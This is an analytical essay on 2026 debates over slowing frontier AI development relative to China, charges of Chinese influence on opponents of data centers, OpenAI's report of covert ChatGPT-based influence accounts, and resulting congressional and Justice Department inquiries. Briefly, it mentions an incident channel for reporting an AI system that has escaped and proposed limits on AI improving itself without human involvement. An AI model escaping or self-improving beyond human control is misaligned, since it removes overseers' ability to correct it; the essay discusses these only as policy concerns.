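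These demands affect how long America can slow down without losing its lead. It stays ahead as long as its own delay, *a*, is smaller than its present lead plus China's delay, *L* + *c*. Chip controls and limits on distillation raise *c*, so each allows a longer slowdown. They would also protect Anthropic's business. Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a threat to national security, but it can be both, since a Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs may take Anthropic's customers and shorten the American lead.

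### The replies in Washington

President Trump responded the next day. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, though he also spoke of adding guardrails. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) gives his reasoning as "whoever wins AI wins."

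House Speaker Mike Johnson said on the same Sunday that Congress would not lead the regulation of AI safety. He accepted the need for some safeguards but called losing the American edge a national security threat. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that two days later he said a moratorium on AI development would mean losing that edge, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but it was important to stay ahead of China.

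Johnson rejected a moratorium, but Amodei had not proposed one and had explicitly ruled out halting development. Bessent's position is close to Amodei's. Both men want accountable companies and an American lead, and Amodei agreed with Bessent in the essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. They disagree about whether a country can slow down and stay ahead at the same time.

Commentators pressed the charge harder than Bessent did. The British online magazine UnHerd published Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, which praised Trump's instincts on the subject.

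### The Chinese response

Beijing did not welcome the plan, despite the charge that it would help China. On September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition," which he said would hamper the global governance of AI.

Chinese experts and state media were more direct. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, that American companies were nervous about Chinese models, and that a leader struggling to keep its position wants "everyone else to slow down." He doubted that any company would slow down. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University,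 warned against using AI governance "to lock in existing technological advantages."

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reprints an excerpt in which China Daily accused Amodei and his allies of wanting to "blunt China's AI advance," win friendly policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* describes a Global Times commentary that likened Amodei's words to Cold War tactics. The commentary's writer argued that excluding China would itself make a loss of control over AI more likely.

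These are state outlets, and they chose experts who agreed with them, but their reading of the proposal as containment has a basis in Amodei's text. He says he wants China to have fewer chips and less access to American models, and his limit would keep American companies ahead throughout the slowdown.

The hostile reception is weak evidence against the claim that the plan favors China. The Chinese critics mostly objected to the chip controls and the exclusion of China, and they might have reacted differently to a slowdown without either. A government can also publicly denounce a plan it privately welcomes. Testing the policy charge requires examining how each kind of slowdown would affect the lead.

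### A slowdown by the United States alone

Johnson's warning fits this case best. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers carry on as before, *c* is zero and China moves ahead once the delay exceeds the American lead. The charge therefore depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The newsletter compares them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind another. Chinese developers can use distillation, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, train on the same practice tasks at lower cost, read American researchers' posts and benefit from espionage.

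ChinaTalk examines two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits the companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. This would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. For a rough estimate, suppose that America's tenfold advantage in compute, Alexander's figure, accounts for the entire 13 to 14 months. Giving up half of the compute would then set America back about four months, since a factor of two is about three-tenths of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. America would keep two or three months of its present lead. If talent and data explain part of the gap, the loss would be smaller. The effect of limiting automated research is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much automation will speed up development.

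In the other scenario, companies keep building models but hold them back longer for safety tests. If following American models speeds Chinese developers up by six months, and American companies hold each model for six extra months, the gap might barely change, because the followers would be learning from older models. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before inside the companies. The argument depends on the models staying secret. If spies could steal unreleased models, Chinese developers could follow as closely as ever, which is a good reason for Amodei's demand for better security.

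ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. That conclusion depends heavily on how much an American delay would also slow Chinese developers, who benefit from following American ones. Starting from a lead of six and a half months, a one-year delay would leave the United States a month and a half ahead if Chinese developers lost seven months, but three and a half months behind if they lost only two.

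The cycling comparison also suggests that catching up is easier than overtaking. A follower can use American work to catch up with the United States, but must then advance without that help. The policy charge against a unilateral slowdown is therefore a strong warning that China would catch up. To show that China would pull ahead, a critic needs evidence that Chinese developers can advance quickly without anyone to follow.

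### A slowdown limited to the lead

Amodei's condition is meant to defeat the charge by definition, since companies that never slow down by more than their lead can't lose that lead. Applying the condition requires knowing how large the lead is.

Government estimates in 2026 put the lead at about four to eight months, depending on the model and the skill. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never says what the lead is in. A country could have the best model at mathematics while its rival has more robots, more factories or better drones. Bauschard adds that drones require minerals, components, trained units and supply lines, so a better model doesn't by itself bring military dominance. He would count only a capability gap that changes what one side can do to the other, such as by enabling cyberattacks that the other can't detect or repair.

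His standard would make the condition more useful. If the United States fears a particular military capability, it should measure its lead in that capability rather than in general test scores. But much of the evidence would be secret. Amodei's embedded evaluators could report how advanced the unreleased American models are, but nobody would be doing the same at Moonshot. An error of two months in estimating the lead would matter because the allowance is only four to eight months.

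Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but if Chinese developers keep their pace, a slowdown limited to the American lead can gain no more than the lead itself. American developers working at three-quarters speed could make a six-month lead last two years, but they would still reach any given capability only six months later than at full speed. Gaining a year would require Chinese developers to lose about six months as well, whether through chip controls, an end to distillation or the lack of new American models to learn from. Amodei's demands on China are therefore necessary to his plan unless China also agrees to slow down.

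If the slowdown lasted until the American lead ran out, American companies would have to return to full speed with Chinese rivals beside them and more dangerous models than they have now. In May, Anthropic itself had warned against a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest. A cautious government would keep part of the lead in reserve, which would make the slowdown shorter still. It would also need its own estimate of the lead, because a company that wants to speed up has a reason to claim that China is close behind.

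The charge is partly true of this proposal, which would deliberately let China narrow the American lead. China would move ahead only if the Americans overestimated their lead or failed to speed up in time.

### A slowdown matched by China

If both countries agree to the same delay and keep to it, the lead does not change and the policy charge fails. Most advocates of a pause want one that binds both countries. When asked about China, the campaign group PauseAI says it mainly wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign, according to a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

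The difficulty is verification, because each side would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and whether it is using them to train large models. Large data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, but seeing what their chips are computing is much harder. A rule against automating AI research would be harder still to check, because researchers could break it with software on machines that have legitimate uses. In his summary of the third step, Amodei says little more than that governments should take these problems seriously.

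Inspectors don't need to catch every violation. If America leads by six months and China secretly returns to full speed, America stays ahead for about six months, or about a year if China cheats at half speed. Inspections would work if they revealed serious cheating within that time and American companies could then resume quickly. The smaller the lead, the better the inspections must be. This gives the United States a reason to seek an agreement before it uses up its lead by slowing down alone, since there would be no such margin if the two countries were level.

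America's lead makes the agreement safer for Washington, but it also makes Beijing less likely to sign, because China would be accepting second place. Xin's complaint about locking in advantages applies to an equal slowdown. Beijing might ask for chips in return, but Amodei wants to keep chips from China, and concessions on chips would reduce the lead that protects America against cheating. Both governments might accept such a bargain if they thought unchecked AI threatened them, just as rivals have agreed to limit weapons that endangered them both.

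Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, that Amodei's language makes cooperation with China harder. He doubts that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger." He would rather emphasize what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei mentions in his essay. The advice is sensible, although governments have negotiated after worse insults, and the terms on chips would probably matter more to Beijing than how Amodei describes China.

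Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. According to Shultz, the most he would say in the interview was that the US and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons. Shultz also faults him for implying, without evidence, that people in China don't worry about losing control of AI. In fact, Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards and internet authorities want AI monitored because it may develop beyond human control.

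### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes that Chinese developers would keep going if the Americans slowed down. Many people go further and assume that China is racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that Americans created this narrative.

There is good evidence that Americans promoted the idea of an AI race with China. Alexandr Wang did so in a newspaper advertisement, and Transformer cites an essay against AI regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI." The word "race" also implies a finish line, a winner and a decisive prize. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questions that picture, drawing on an annual letter by Dan Wang, who writes about China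 and technology. Beijing's stated priorities are consistent with those doubts. In August 2025 the Chinese cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi wrote that the United States still leads in capability while China competes "on cost, openness and distribution."

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that its ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company aims to build general AI. Qi also cites a Stanford report that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 percent. Companies that far along don't need instruction from the party to keep going, and the party could decide to back them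 more heavily if either goal looked close.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible, since the Chinese government may care most about putting AI to use while some Chinese companies aim for the most powerful AI they can build. The companies matter more for a unilateral or lead-limited slowdown, because even a firm that only wants to sell good models could overtake a rival that stopped advancing for long enough. The government matters more for a matched slowdown. If Beijing isn't set on superintelligence, it gives up less by agreeing to limits on it, so an agreement should be easier to reach than the race narrative suggests.

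Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. An overwhelming American lead could therefore be dangerous, a risk that neither Trump nor Johnson considered in their replies.

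### The dialogue announced on September 25

Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had accepted that name, but the Chinese statement issued the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

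The difference in names may be slight, but it reflects the dispute about the race. The American title names the technology that Washington fears losing to China, while the Chinese title covers all AI. Beijing did say it valued Washington's use of the term.

An incident channel would let one government tell the other that an AI system had escaped or attacked something, and it could prevent either side from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. It would do much less than a matched slowdown, because it would not limit training or allow data center inspections. For the dialogue to lead to a matched slowdown, the two governments would have to take up chips and inspections, on which their interests conflict most.

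In a November footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the new hotline. He now described his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that it set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still thought a complete pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

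Trump's allies fear that Amodei's plan would slow America too much, but some safety advocates want more. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence in the hope of setting a good example, and that its example is still "woefully inadequate."

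## Charges of Chinese influence on critics of AI, April to October 2026

On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a panel in the US Capitol on "the existential threat of AI," almost five months before Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Two of the four speakers, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, are researchers who have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The other two hold posts in Beijing. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance and is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

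Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders for including scientists from China. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if President Trump, who was planning a trip to China in May, could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same. He added that competition between the countries did not rule out cooperation to make AI safe.

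His reply addresses the complaint that Americans should not discuss AI with Chinese experts at all. Listeners could still discount what Xue said because he advises the Chinese government. But he spoke openly and under his own name, and the foreign-agent laws target hidden relationships.

A month before the panel, Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centers nationwide, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored it in the House. Two Senate Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, argued that the bill would help China. Warner called it "idiocy," and Fetterman called it "China First." Other critics soon made the separate charge of Chinese influence.

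### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

On May 18 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for American leadership in computing, published the most detailed version of that charge, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter at the Treasury and before that ran public policy for Riot Platforms, a company that deals in digital assets and AI infrastructure. His ties and the institute's advocacy are reasons to check his evidence, much of which comes from tax filings, grant lists and published articles.

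Lyman accepts that Americans have legitimate worries about water, electricity prices and the power grid, but he wants them to know who pays for the campaigns they hear. He describes three streams of foreign influence (state media, a network of American nonprofits and foreign billionaires) and calls Sanders's panel the "culmination" of the campaign.

#### State media

The first stream is the easiest to document. In October 2025 CGTN, China's state broadcaster, ran a video that blamed data centers for a spike in American energy prices. China Daily made a similar argument in March 2026, and Global Times wrote in April that American data centers faced a "difficult birth." The Russian broadcaster RT promoted campaigns to ban data centers in four states. Lyman points out that the Chinese government pays up to half of the energy costs of its own AI data centers.

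That is a fair charge of hypocrisy. But the outlets published all of this openly, and Lyman gives no figures for how many Americans saw it. The Global Times article also doesn't fit his pattern very well, because it blamed the "difficult birth" on Washington's "unilateralist policies" and America's dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. That is an argument against trade barriers, and not obviously one against data centers.

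Lyman connects the panel to this stream through the two Chinese speakers. Zeng has written for China Daily and Global Times, and both papers have featured Xue several times. Lyman says the two men had spent years "executing Chinese state media's English-language playbook" on the debates the moratorium bill concerns. But the articles and interviews he describes deal with AI governance and chip controls, and none is about American data centers.

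His account of Xue also contains mistakes. He says CGTN interviewed Xue "less than three months" before the panel, but he dates the interview to February 20, 2025, fourteen months before it. He says Xue called American chip controls "counterproductive," though the word comes from CGTN's summary of the interview. He then claims that Xue repeated this position in the Capitol, but the only remarks he quotes from the panel are that the AI race is "an inaccurate narrative" and that the two countries need "safe zones" of cooperation on AI safety.

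Researchers in Britain and Australia have also questioned the idea of a race. In September the Trump administration itself agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents, a modest form of the cooperation Xue had proposed.

#### The Singham network

Neville Roy Singham, the main figure in the second stream, is an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and used to consult for the Chinese company Huawei. He sold his company and gave much of his wealth to left-wing nonprofits. Lyman cites a Fox News count that he gave about $278 million to six American groups between 2017 and 2023. In 2023 The New York Times called his network a "global web of Chinese propaganda" and reported that its members shared staff and office space and had cross-posted one another's work hundreds of times.

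This is the strongest part of the report. The funding exists, the groups work together, and they have sided with Beijing for years. It is unclear whether anyone in the Chinese government pays for or directs their work. In 2023, Singham denied to the Times that he took instructions from any government or political party.

Lyman's evidence that Beijing funds the network comes from a chargesheet that the Delhi police filed in May 2024 against NewsClick, an Indian news site that Singham also funded. In it, the police named the Chinese government as the network's "ultimate paymaster." A chargesheet contains police accusations that a court has not yet tested. Lyman describes it correctly in the body of his report, but in his conclusion he says that Singham's payments in India "were judicially identified as flowing from the Chinese government."

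A narrower legal case would not require proof that Beijing was involved. Because Singham lives in Shanghai, he can count as a foreign principal himself, and an American group that did political work at his request might have to register under FARA. Prosecutors would need evidence of such requests.

Most of the network's publications that Lyman cites are about chips. In 2021 Tricontinental, a research institute that Singham funds, accused Washington of using its hold over semiconductors to "delay or even block China's progress." In 2023 it opened a newsletter on chips by quoting a spokeswoman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Lyman says the institute parroted Beijing's position. It clearly agreed with Beijing, but a Marxist institute could oppose American export controls out of conviction. Some American supporters of chip sales also think the controls backfire, so that opinion alone doesn't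 show that someone works for Beijing.

Lyman also bases his claims on timing. On March 27, 2026, Tricontinental published a study of how China was overcoming American technology controls. The same day, Peoples Dispatch, another outlet in the network, published an article attacking the use of Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven system in the war on Iran. Lyman writes that same-day publication by sister outlets "is often the signature of a coordinated messaging operation." But the two articles had different subjects, and outlets that share staff could easily coordinate without instruction from China.

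CodePink, an antiwar group, is the clearest link between Singham's money and opposition to data centers. His wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded it, and the Times found that groups in his network had supplied about a quarter of its budget. In January 2026 CodePink published an article against American data centers, including two that Meta is building, and tied its opposition to "the new Cold War on China." Lyman notes that the phrase had appeared in a 2023 article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. But that article was promoting a letter by CodePink and another American group, so it is poor evidence that CodePink took its language from Beijing.

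#### The foreign billionaires

The donors in the third stream are European. The Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss has moved about $700 million into American nonprofits through two organizations he founded. The Oak Foundation, founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker, gave American groups more than $750 million over a decade. Lyman puts the total from six funders with foreign ties at more than $2 billion and says "a significant portion" now goes to the organizations driving the campaign against data centers.

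Lyman gives only one total for those organizations, from the American Energy Institute, which counted 12 groups that oppose data centers and had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, most of them Swiss, British or Danish. That is about 2 percent of $2 billion, though the comparison is rough because the two counts may cover different donors. Lyman also doesn't say how much of the $39 million paid for work on data centers rather than the climate and consumer campaigns for which many of these groups are better known.

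Lyman calls one chain of funding the "cleanest" in the public record. In 2024 the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter rules on banks. In December 2025 Americans for Financial Reform and more than 230 other organizations signed a letter, organized by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, demanding a national moratorium on new data centers. Sanders introduced his bill, which made similar demands, 107 days later. Lyman says "that kind of efficiency" usually points to coordinated advocacy rather than a spontaneous grassroots movement.

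The advocacy was certainly coordinated, since 230 groups signed the same letter. They made their demand in public, and a sympathetic senator took it up within four months, which is roughly the response such letters usually seek. The grant came before the letter, and Lyman doesn't show that anyone at the foundation asked for a moratorium.

The only Chinese connection he finds here is the Oak Foundation's grants to environmental groups that wanted to reduce emissions from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. One recipient is based in Beijing and works with the Chinese government. The grants had nothing to do with AI.

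Lyman calls the three streams a single influence campaign throughout, but he never claims to have shown that they work together. Near the end he leaves formal coordination as "a question for FARA enforcement, the IRS, and the intelligence community." Members of Congress repeated the claim of a single campaign more often than they repeated this reservation.

### The covert accounts

Three weeks later OpenAI published evidence of actual covert activity. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China, that the company had banned. The users wrote prompts in Chinese. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China.

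The investigators named the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon." Its operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They had ChatGPT write short comments in English and make images blaming AI data centers for higher household electricity bills. In one case they asked for comic strips about the prices a power grid operator paid in its capacity auctions, in which it buys a guarantee of future supply. Accounts with false identities posted the results on X with links to real news stories about those auctions.

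The same operators harassed Chinese dissidents abroad. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to persuade a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to criticize American policy. They had ChatGPT edit a work report that discussed how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed some.

The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs," dealt mostly with trade. Its users asked for comments and cartoons criticizing American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology, and specified that the cartoons should show Trump but not Xi. They used terms typical of people who work with China's public security system, though the investigators could not establish who employed them. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

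Most of the posts drew "little or no observable engagement." The investigators put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. Operations in Category One stay on one platform and don't spread beyond their own accounts. The investigators called the argument over AI policy "a legitimate debate" and said that the operators had exploited existing concerns about energy prices and the local effects of construction. They named no American advocacy group as a participant.

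OpenAI has an interest here too, since it needs data centers and the second cluster was connected to accounts that attacked it directly. Its investigators can see only the operators who use its products, so they would have missed any who wrote their own posts or used Chinese models. Their finding of low engagement is more credible because a larger operation would have suited the company better.

In August, X found a much bigger operation of roughly 200,000 suspected fake Chinese accounts, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). About 200 of them were posting claims that data centers raised electricity prices or strained the grid.

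These posts can't explain how widely Americans had turned against data centers. By May, towns and counties had passed at least 54 moratoriums. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, support for new ones fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026. The OpenAI evidence fits a simpler account, in which Chinese contractors read American news about electricity prices and tried to use the existing anger.

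### The letters to the administration

Republicans in Congress acted on Lyman's findings before OpenAI published its own. On June 4 Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and the two co-chairs of the president's science council, one of whom was David Sacks. Two subcommittee chairmen, Bob Latta and John Joyce, also signed the letter. They asked for a briefing by June 18 on what the administration was doing about foreign influence campaigns. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* quotes them describing "a coordinated effort to slow U.S. growth in AI development."

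They relied on Lyman and on Power The Future, a group that supports the energy industry against environmentalists. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) observed that neither report established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. The reports documented funding and similar messages, and alleged a shared ideology. Power The Future's *Get the Truth* blamed "the same environmental left" that had spent more than $150 million electing Democrats in 2024. If that is right, the campaign has a powerful American sponsor, and Beijing's help would have made little difference.

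Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said in May that some of the opposition came from "foreign-sourced dark money." But on the day of Guthrie's letter, Trump told a reporter that he was not worried about China funding the movement, and added that the two countries "do things" to each other.

Portuondo also reported the reply of Food & Water Watch, whose policy director, Jim Walsh, attributed opposition to data centers to rising energy bills, water use in drought-stricken places, and pollution. The group called the letter's claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to the technology industry. Local opposition in Guthrie's own district gives Walsh's explanation some support. Two Kentucky counties there had passed one-year moratoriums, and a third voted down a data center after 3,000 people signed a petition, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*.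 Worry about a nearby project is a more likely explanation for those signatures than Chinese money.

Developers had also started to use the charge. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, blamed Chinese Communist Party influence campaigns for local opposition to his huge data center project in Utah. He later agreed to shrink the project by 75 percent after demands from residents and the state's Republican governor, Spencer Cox.

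Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas went further than Guthrie. On June 10, the day OpenAI released its findings, he asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche for a full investigation and sent a copy of the letter to the director of the CIA. In the letter (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026), he cited only Lyman's report and the Times investigation of Singham, and wrote that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government ultimately funds the network. Lyman had presented an allegation by the Delhi police as a judicial finding, and within about three weeks Cotton presented it as the finding of several investigations. Neither man cited new evidence for the change.

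Cotton also treated the European foundations' money as part of a Chinese-led campaign. He described a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party," and he counted charities that had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy among those tied to its campaign. In Lyman's report, that money comes from the European foundations.

On July 21 Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans sent Blanche a third request. They had more sources to cite by then, including OpenAI's report, a second report by Lyman and a Fox News article about a federal grand jury investigating Singham's funding. They wrote that recent reporting raised questions about how far foreign-linked entities "may be shaping these debates" (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). They cited OpenAI for this claim, although its investigators had found no sign that the operation shifted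 public opinion.

Their request was also the broadest. Guthrie and Cotton had written mainly about data centers. Gooden and his colleagues asked the department to review whether foreign money behind "AI-related advocacy efforts" was properly disclosed, and whether any organizations that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. Taken literally, the second question would cover Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, Anthropic, which wants to stop such sales, and think tanks on both sides. Each would have to register only if it acted for a foreign principal.

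### The Justice Department's notice

On September 16 the Justice Department published a general reminder about FARA and Section 951. It warned of civil and criminal penalties for anyone who works in the United States under foreign direction without registering. Public activity as a foreign power's agent can require registration, including demonstrations meant to advance that power's propaganda or other goals.

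The department added a passage on the First Amendment, which The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* reprints. In it, the department promised not to inhibit "anyone's constitutionally protected right to free speech and free expression," and said that nobody's political associations, activities or beliefs would improperly influence its decisions. The passages the newspaper reprints don't mention AI or data centers.

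The journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, thought the department had opponents of AI in mind and argued that the administration had declared war on them. He pointed out that, two days before the notice, Trump had begun a series of posts tracing opposition to AI to China. He conceded that the department had not identified any particular protests.

The timing makes his suspicion reasonable, but like Lyman, he treats closeness in time as a sign of common purpose. Klippenstein also misstates the legal risk. He tells readers that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public must notify the government. The department's warning was about people who do so as that power's agents, so a protester who has never dealt with a foreign government has nothing to report.

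Lawyers read the notice as a possible change in enforcement. In February 2025 the department had said it would limit criminal cases under these laws to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage," according to Mondaq's *FARA's Future*. The law firm Wiley told clients in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* that enforcement had been relatively light over the past year and might increase. Prosecutors had used FARA against peace campaigners in 1951, so protest organizers had some reason to pay attention even though the law had not changed.

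### The tax inquiry

The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, began investigating Singham's groups before anyone in Congress connected them with data centers. Its chairman, Jason Smith of Missouri, wrote to The People's Forum, a New York group that Singham funds, in September 2025. In an April 2026 letter to the IRS, the committee cited its demands for documents from that group, Tricontinental and the media outlet BreakThrough News (House Ways and Means Committee, 2026). Smith subpoenaed all three in July. His statement in the committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits* accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using American nonprofits "to sow chaos and division" and doesn't mention AI.

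The inquiry expanded to AI on September 22, when Smith and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Bessent and to the chief executive of the IRS. They asked whether tax-exempt groups had knowingly served foreign interests by opposing data centers, and whether intermediaries had concealed where the money came from. Bessent had already criticized Sanders's panel in April, and his former speechwriter had written the report that the chairmen relied on.

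Their evidence came largely from Lyman's second report, which concerns the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party in the United States. According to RedState, he tied the party to 21 campaigns against data centers in 14 states. He credited those campaigns with contributing to ten moratoriums, one permanent ban, and the rejection or abandonment of four projects, which together affected nearly $24 billion in planned investment. He also found that the party and BreakThrough News share leaders. Eugene Puryear co-founded both, and Ben Becker, the editor in chief of BreakThrough News, sits on the party's central committee.

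This is much better evidence than shared phrases and publication dates. It makes a good case that people close to Singham's network are active in many local fights, but how much they matter is less clear. Even if the party's part in all ten moratoriums had been decisive, those would be fewer than a fifth of the 54 Lyman had counted in May. Local officials voted for each of them, and most must have heard from residents who had never met a member of the party. Smith told reporters that the movement was not organic but "a machine with Shanghai Singham at the helm," a claim far stronger than these figures support.

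In September, State Armor, a group that campaigns against Chinese influence, made the charge against the Environmental Law Institute in a letter to five Republican committee chairmen. The institute offers climate science courses to judges and has a long history of contacts with Chinese institutions. State Armor called it a leading voice against data centers. The Western Journal's *Institute Training US Judges on Climate May Be CCP-Linked* traces that claim to two items on the institute's website. One was a public webinar on how much water data centers use. The other was an article by a former Clinton administration official in the institute's journal, which accepts outside submissions.

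The three groups under subpoena still refused to hand over the documents. On October 9 BreakThrough News accused the committee of targeting its journalists for their political views and said it receives no outside editorial direction. That denial addresses the main question under FARA, and the records the committee wants, including communications with Singham, could help confirm or refute it. The outlet's lawyers also argued that the subpoena violated the First Amendment. The committee replied that it was investigating money and control, not political speech.

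On October 13 Smith gave the groups a week to comply. Otherwise, he said, "their leaders will answer the Committee's questions under oath." *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the committee might question 21 people, several of them journalists. Deposing journalists would make it harder for the committee to maintain its distinction between money and speech.

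### AI safety groups and the opponents of data centers

None of these officials publicly accused an AI safety organization by name. Cotton named only Singham's network as a whole, and Gooden and his colleagues named only the Party for Socialism and Liberation. Press accounts of the letters by Guthrie and by Smith and Moolenaar mention that party, Singham's groups and environmentalists. Lyman's list, the longest, includes the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, because it published a guide for people who want to stop data centers through state and local policy. He describes that guide and a similar one from the racial justice group MediaJustice as domestic work that other, partly foreign-funded groups could use.

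Anthropic and Singham's network are opponents on chip policy. Tricontinental and Chinese state media attack the export controls that Anthropic wants to tighten, and Peoples Dispatch has attacked Anthropic's product.

Sanders, who wants to halt data centers, brought the two camps together by inviting researchers who fear human extinction to his panel. Lyman identifies two of the four speakers as affiliates of the Chinese government and doesn't name Tegmark or Krueger. But he opens his report by warning that rivals such as China should not influence "the discussion about AI safety," then turns to data centers. Cotton described the panel as one on "the existential threat of AI" in a letter that was otherwise about construction projects. Readers of either document could conclude that concern about AI's dangers is part of the alleged campaign.

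The AI industry has meanwhile asked for closer ties with law enforcement. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported in November that industry groups had spent months lobbying to let AI companies and federal agencies exchange more information about American citizens. The groups also want the government to create a new "critical infrastructure" designation for the industry.

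## The Institute of Pacific Relations, 1950 to 1960

In 1951, Senate investigators seized the files of the Institute of Pacific Relations, a private research organization whose name appeared on hundreds of books, including much of the leading scholarship on China, Japan and Southeast Asia. Its accusers claimed that it had helped Mao Zedong's Communists win power in China.

YMCA officials, academics and Hawaiian businessmen founded the institute in Honolulu in 1925. Its journal, Pacific Affairs, which is still published, describes it as a private, non-partisan forum whose members met as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Each participating country, including the Soviet Union, had a national council. The American council soon dominated the institute, and the headquarters moved to New York in the 1930s. Businesses and foundations, above all the Rockefeller Foundation,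 paid for the work.

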